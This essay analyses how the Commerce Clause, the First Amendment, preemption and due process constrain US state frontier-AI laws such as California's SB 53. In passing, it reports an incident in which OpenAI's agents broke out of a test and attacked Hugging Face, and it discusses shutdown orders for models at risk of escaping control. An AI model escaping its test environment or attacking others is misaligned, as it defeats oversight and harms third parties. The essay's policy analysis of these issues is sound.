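Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts almost always strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states. If a law treats everyone alike, courts use a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) to decide whether the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order that required a company to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, although it could do so more efficiently elsewhere.

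The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's Proposition 12. The law bans the sale of pork from cruelly confined animals, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on other states. The Court rejected an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state.

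But the justices disagreed about the Pike test. Three thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against California's moral and health interests. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That California Pork Regulations Do Not Violate the Dormant* points out that a majority preserved the test. Five justices also thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, so a company with better evidence might win.

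If a company trains a frontier model in Texas and sells access to it in California, California can probably require the company to publish a framework under SB 53. A state may set conditions on what people sell there, and publishing a document does not change how the company trains the model. SB 53 also does not favour local companies, since several of the companies that bear its costs are Californian.

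Opponents have a better argument against laws that would change the model itself. A Lawfare article notes that developers do not train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules can alter the product for the whole country. The Yale Journal on Regulation makes the same point by contrasting AI with pork production. A farmer can build new pens for pork sold in California, but training a second frontier model for the Bay Area would be "a billion dollar undertaking".

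This is a reasonable objection to some of the standards California might write under its November 2026 plan, but it has little to do with SB 53. It also leaves out the safeguards that companies add outside the main training run. For example, a company could turn on an extra filter for Californian users without retraining its model.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that bills like those in California and New York impose costs far greater than their local benefits. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but they are right to compare costs with local benefits. However, nobody can measure the benefits. If compliance cost 12 companies $5 million a year each, the burden would be $60 million. If the law also cut the yearly chance of a disaster that killed 100,000 Californians by one in 1,000, it would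 save an average of 100 lives a year, worth $1.3 billion at the roughly $13 million per life that federal agencies use. If it cut the chance by only one in 100,000, the benefit would be $13 million and the state might lose in court. A judge has no good way to choose between those figures, which is a reason to leave the decision to legislators.

The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* cites the RAISE Act sponsor's wish to protect "everyone in the city, state, country, and world" as an example of states legislating for the whole nation. That goal sounds more suited to Congress than to a state legislature, but a New York law is no less useful to New Yorkers because it also helps people in other states.

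California's claim to regulate a model is weakest if the model never enters the state. SB 53's definitions don't mention where training happens, so they seem to cover a Texas company that uses its model only in its own offices. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* quotes passages in which the Supreme Court left room to challenge laws that regulate conduct wholly outside the state, particularly conduct with no harmful effects inside it. California could reply that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which is based in New York, so a test in Texas could harm Californians too.

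No court has ruled on whether a risk of that kind is enough to justify state regulation. It would probably be enough for California to regulate a company whose managers work in San Francisco and whose computers are in Texas, because the state would be regulating decisions made within its borders. A cap on automated research would be much harder to defend if the company had no staff, computers or customers in California.

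### Facts and opinions in a safety framework

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. The courts' test depends on what the company must say:

| Required statement | Test | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, uncontroversial information about the company's own products or services | *Zauderer* (1985) | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome |
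| Other commercial speech | Intermediate scrutiny | The rule advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Opinion and other non-commercial speech | Strict scrutiny | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

In *Zauderer*, a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let Ohio make him add that they might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the lenient test from *Zauderer* to a notice that California made licensed anti-abortion pregnancy centres post. It refused because the notice, which told clients about the state's free or low-cost abortions, concerned a controversial subject and services the centres did not provide.

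SB 53 has to satisfy the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (FindLaw), decided in 2024, the court considered a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. California argued that a company only had to report policies it already had. The court rejected this argument because the reports would still reveal a company's views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". It applied strict scrutiny and ordered the lower court to block those provisions. It left open whether a state could require companies to publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce them.

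Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, thinks the court missed the main problem, which is that compulsory questions distort a publisher's editorial choices. That reasoning would probably help defend SB 53, since a plan to prevent bioweapons has little to do with which opinions a chatbot may express.

A November 9, 2026, ruling on California's climate laws is a closer parallel to SB 53 and much more worrying for the state. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a requirement that companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, and let it stand. But it found another law, SB 261, probably unconstitutional. That law would make companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish reports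 on their climate-related financial risks every two years (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that the judges objected to "subjective, forward-looking judgments" on a politically contested issue. They thought the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead.

A company that challenged SB 53 would surely quote that ruling. SB 53 also requires a large developer to predict dangers, decide which of them matter and explain what it will do about them. Catastrophic AI risk is politically contested too, and a company that believed the risk was imaginary would still have to publish a framework about it.

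California's best reply is that a framework describes the company's own products and conduct. A promise to test, before release, whether a model can help with pathogens is more like a report of the company's own emissions than a forecast of how climate change might affect its business. This argument is convincing for test results, safeguards and incident reports, but less so for the part of a framework that must explain how the company decides what counts as dangerous.

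If strict scrutiny applied, preventing mass deaths would count as a compelling interest. The parties would dispute whether California could serve that interest with less compelled speech, for example through confidential reports to Cal OES. The state could answer that watchdogs have spotted apparent violations only because the documents are public, and that voluntary disclosure had produced inconsistent reporting before SB 53.

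If the state could no longer require a framework, it would have little to enforce under the duty to follow one. State-written standards would be safer in this respect, because a rule about how to store model weights regulates conduct rather than speech. But a standard that made a model refuse certain questions would raise xAI's Colorado claim again, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers are speech at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

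No court has ruled on a published AI safety framework. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which could rule differently on nearly identical text.

### The training-data case

The next relevant ruling will probably come from xAI's suit over AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, this California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that xAI sued in late 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, claiming under the Fifth that the state would be taking its trade secrets.

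In early March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but an injunction requires likely success. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the trade secrets claim too abstract. A similar claim against SB 53 would be even weaker, because that act lets companies redact trade secrets.

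Bernal did accept that xAI could sue before California tried to penalize it, because the state had not ruled out doing so. A developer could probably challenge SB 53 on the same basis.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supported the law, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency lets people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

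A victory for California would be of limited help to SB 53, because an assessment of catastrophic risk is not plainly factual in the way a list of datasets is.

The frontier laws have not drawn lawsuits, partly because New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect and most large developers already published something like what SB 53 requires. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois act and wrote a governance framework to match all three laws. A company would also look foolish suing over safety rules soon after its agents had attacked someone. Stricter laws would give companies more reason to sue, and Wiblin expects challenges to California's November plan over free speech, due process and the state's reach beyond its borders.

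### A state research cap and federal policy towards China

The Constitution gives the federal government power over foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law meant to help Holocaust survivors and their families make insurance claims. The law required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The president had made an agreement with Germany that favoured voluntary settlements, and the majority found a clear conflict between that policy and California's threat of penalties. The majority also considered the strength of the state's own interest.

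The Trump administration could use this case against a California cap on automated AI research. Trump's December 2025 order makes American dominance in AI national policy, and xAI called that dominance an "economic and security imperative" in its Colorado complaint. A cap would directly slow the leading American companies and leave China free to accelerate. It would also come closer than any other state law to setting the pace of a technology that the federal government considers strategic.

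California has the stronger argument for now. *Garamendi* depended on agreements with foreign governments and a long history of presidents settling international claims, and an executive order about winning the AI race has neither behind it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court also refused to let a president override state law with a memorandum, even to carry out an international court's judgment. California's interest is also stronger than it was in *Garamendi*, because it wants to protect people living there now. And if any state law that weakened an American company against a Chinese rival were invalid, judges would have to strike down many taxes and power-plant rules.

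A state's AI rule could become preempted under *Garamendi* if the United States signed an agreement with China on the pace of AI development and the rule interfered with it. No court has applied *Garamendi* to an AI law.

A shutdown order would create a more immediate security problem if it cut off a model the military was using. It could also provoke a separate constitutional challenge, because states may not regulate the federal government's own operations. California could avoid much of this by exempting federal users, provided they could keep running the model safely on separate computers.

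### A shutdown before a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing first. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) tells courts to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Emergencies are an old exception to the usual right to a hearing before the government acts against someone's property. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy rotten poultry before its owner had a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and had to get an answer within five days.

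California's proposed shutdown order resembles the mining law because the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. If agents were attacking a power grid, waiting for a hearing would defeat the order's purpose, so an immediate order should survive a constitutional challenge.

The companies' best argument is that a state could order a model offline by mistake. Two competent experts may disagree about whether a model is about to escape, whereas an inspector can smell rotten chicken. A few days offline could cost a large developer more than $200 million. A company could also make a vagueness argument, as xAI did in Colorado, against a phrase such as "serious risk" of losing control.

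Constitutional limits are a reason to draft a shutdown power carefully, not to abandon it. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court found New York's procedure for suspending racehorse trainers unconstitutional. The state could suspend a trainer before a hearing, but the law didn't guarantee him a prompt one afterwards. California should therefore require a hearing within a few days of a shutdown. Courts can't rule on the shutdown power until the legislature creates it.

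### Foreign developers and released weights

According to Mondaq, the frontier laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in the three states, which would include a company in Beijing. A New York court can hear a case against a foreign company that deliberately does business in the state. But if the company has no office, staff or bank account in the United States, the state may never collect a penalty, because foreign courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines.

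The thresholds may exclude such a company anyway. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual rule gives:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. Later Chinese models may have used far more, but outsiders would have to estimate it.

A state can still act against American businesses that distribute or use a foreign model. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. A state could also regulate cloud companies that host such models, but its legislature would have to pass a new law defining which models are too dangerous to host.

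A state cannot recover model weights that people have already downloaded. If 100,000 people had copies of a dangerous model and the state persuaded 99.9 per cent of them to delete it, 100 people would still have copies and could make more. The state therefore has to act before the release, but a developer might then claim that publishing weights is speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which programmers read and discuss. Nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights in the same way, and no court appears to have decided whether they receive the same protection.

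### Secrets, export controls and staff

Some evidence about catastrophic risk is classified. Under an order President Obama signed in 2010, federal agencies can give state officials security clearances, and a governor can receive classified information without a background check. But the agency that holds the information decides who needs to know it. A state verifier testing whether an AI model helps with nuclear weapons might not be allowed to learn which of the model's answers are correct.

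Classified evidence would also cause problems in court. If a federal agency warned California that a foreign government was about to seize control of a model, state officials could order a shutdown but might be unable to show a judge the evidence behind it. The developer could fairly object that it had no chance to contest that evidence.

Export controls are also a federal power. California can't stop a company from sending model weights or advanced chips abroad, and it can't cancel a federal restriction that interferes with its own law. For example, when a federal order bars people who are not US citizens from using a model, an auditor can't assign its foreign staff to test it. Many AI researchers are foreign, so this could considerably worsen the shortage of auditors.

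Money and staff also limit what states can do. Utah estimated that HB 286 would cost $208,000 a year, which would not have covered the computing that METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

An emergency desk at Cal OES would need someone qualified to judge an AI incident on duty at all hours. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes just over four full-time employees, or about five after allowing for holidays and sick leave. At $250,000 each in pay and benefits, five people would cost $1.25 million a year, six times Utah's whole estimate. California could easily afford this, but it may struggle to hire qualified people because AI companies can pay them much more. In late November, 80,000 Hours listed two relevant jobs in California's state government, although Wiblin expected dozens more.

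### What an agreement among states could fix

An agreement among states would help most with staffing. If California, New York and Illinois each ran a five-person emergency desk, they would need 15 experts. A shared desk would need five, leaving ten to check frameworks and audits. The states could also keep one list of approved auditors and exchange confidential incident reports, if their legislatures changed secrecy rules where necessary.

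The Constitution requires Congress to approve some agreements between states. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), the Supreme Court held that approval is necessary only if an agreement would increase the states' power at the expense of federal supremacy. An agreement to share experts probably would not do that. States already lend each other staff after hurricanes and wildfires under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996.

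Common standards would make a Commerce Clause challenge harder to win, because a company could not argue that it faced 50 different sets of rules. An agreement among states would not help against a First Amendment challenge, because states cannot jointly compel speech that none of them could compel alone. It would also have only a modest effect on foreign developers. Several large states refusing to buy a product would have more influence than one, but a company that gives its model weights away may not care about losing those sales.

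Only the federal government can share classified evidence, control exports or impose sanctions on a foreign company. Congress could pay for testing that no state could afford, though it would face the same First Amendment limits on compelled disclosure as the states. Preventing a developer in another country from releasing a dangerous model would require that country's cooperation, and a treaty could not recover the model's weights once they had been copied to computers around the world.
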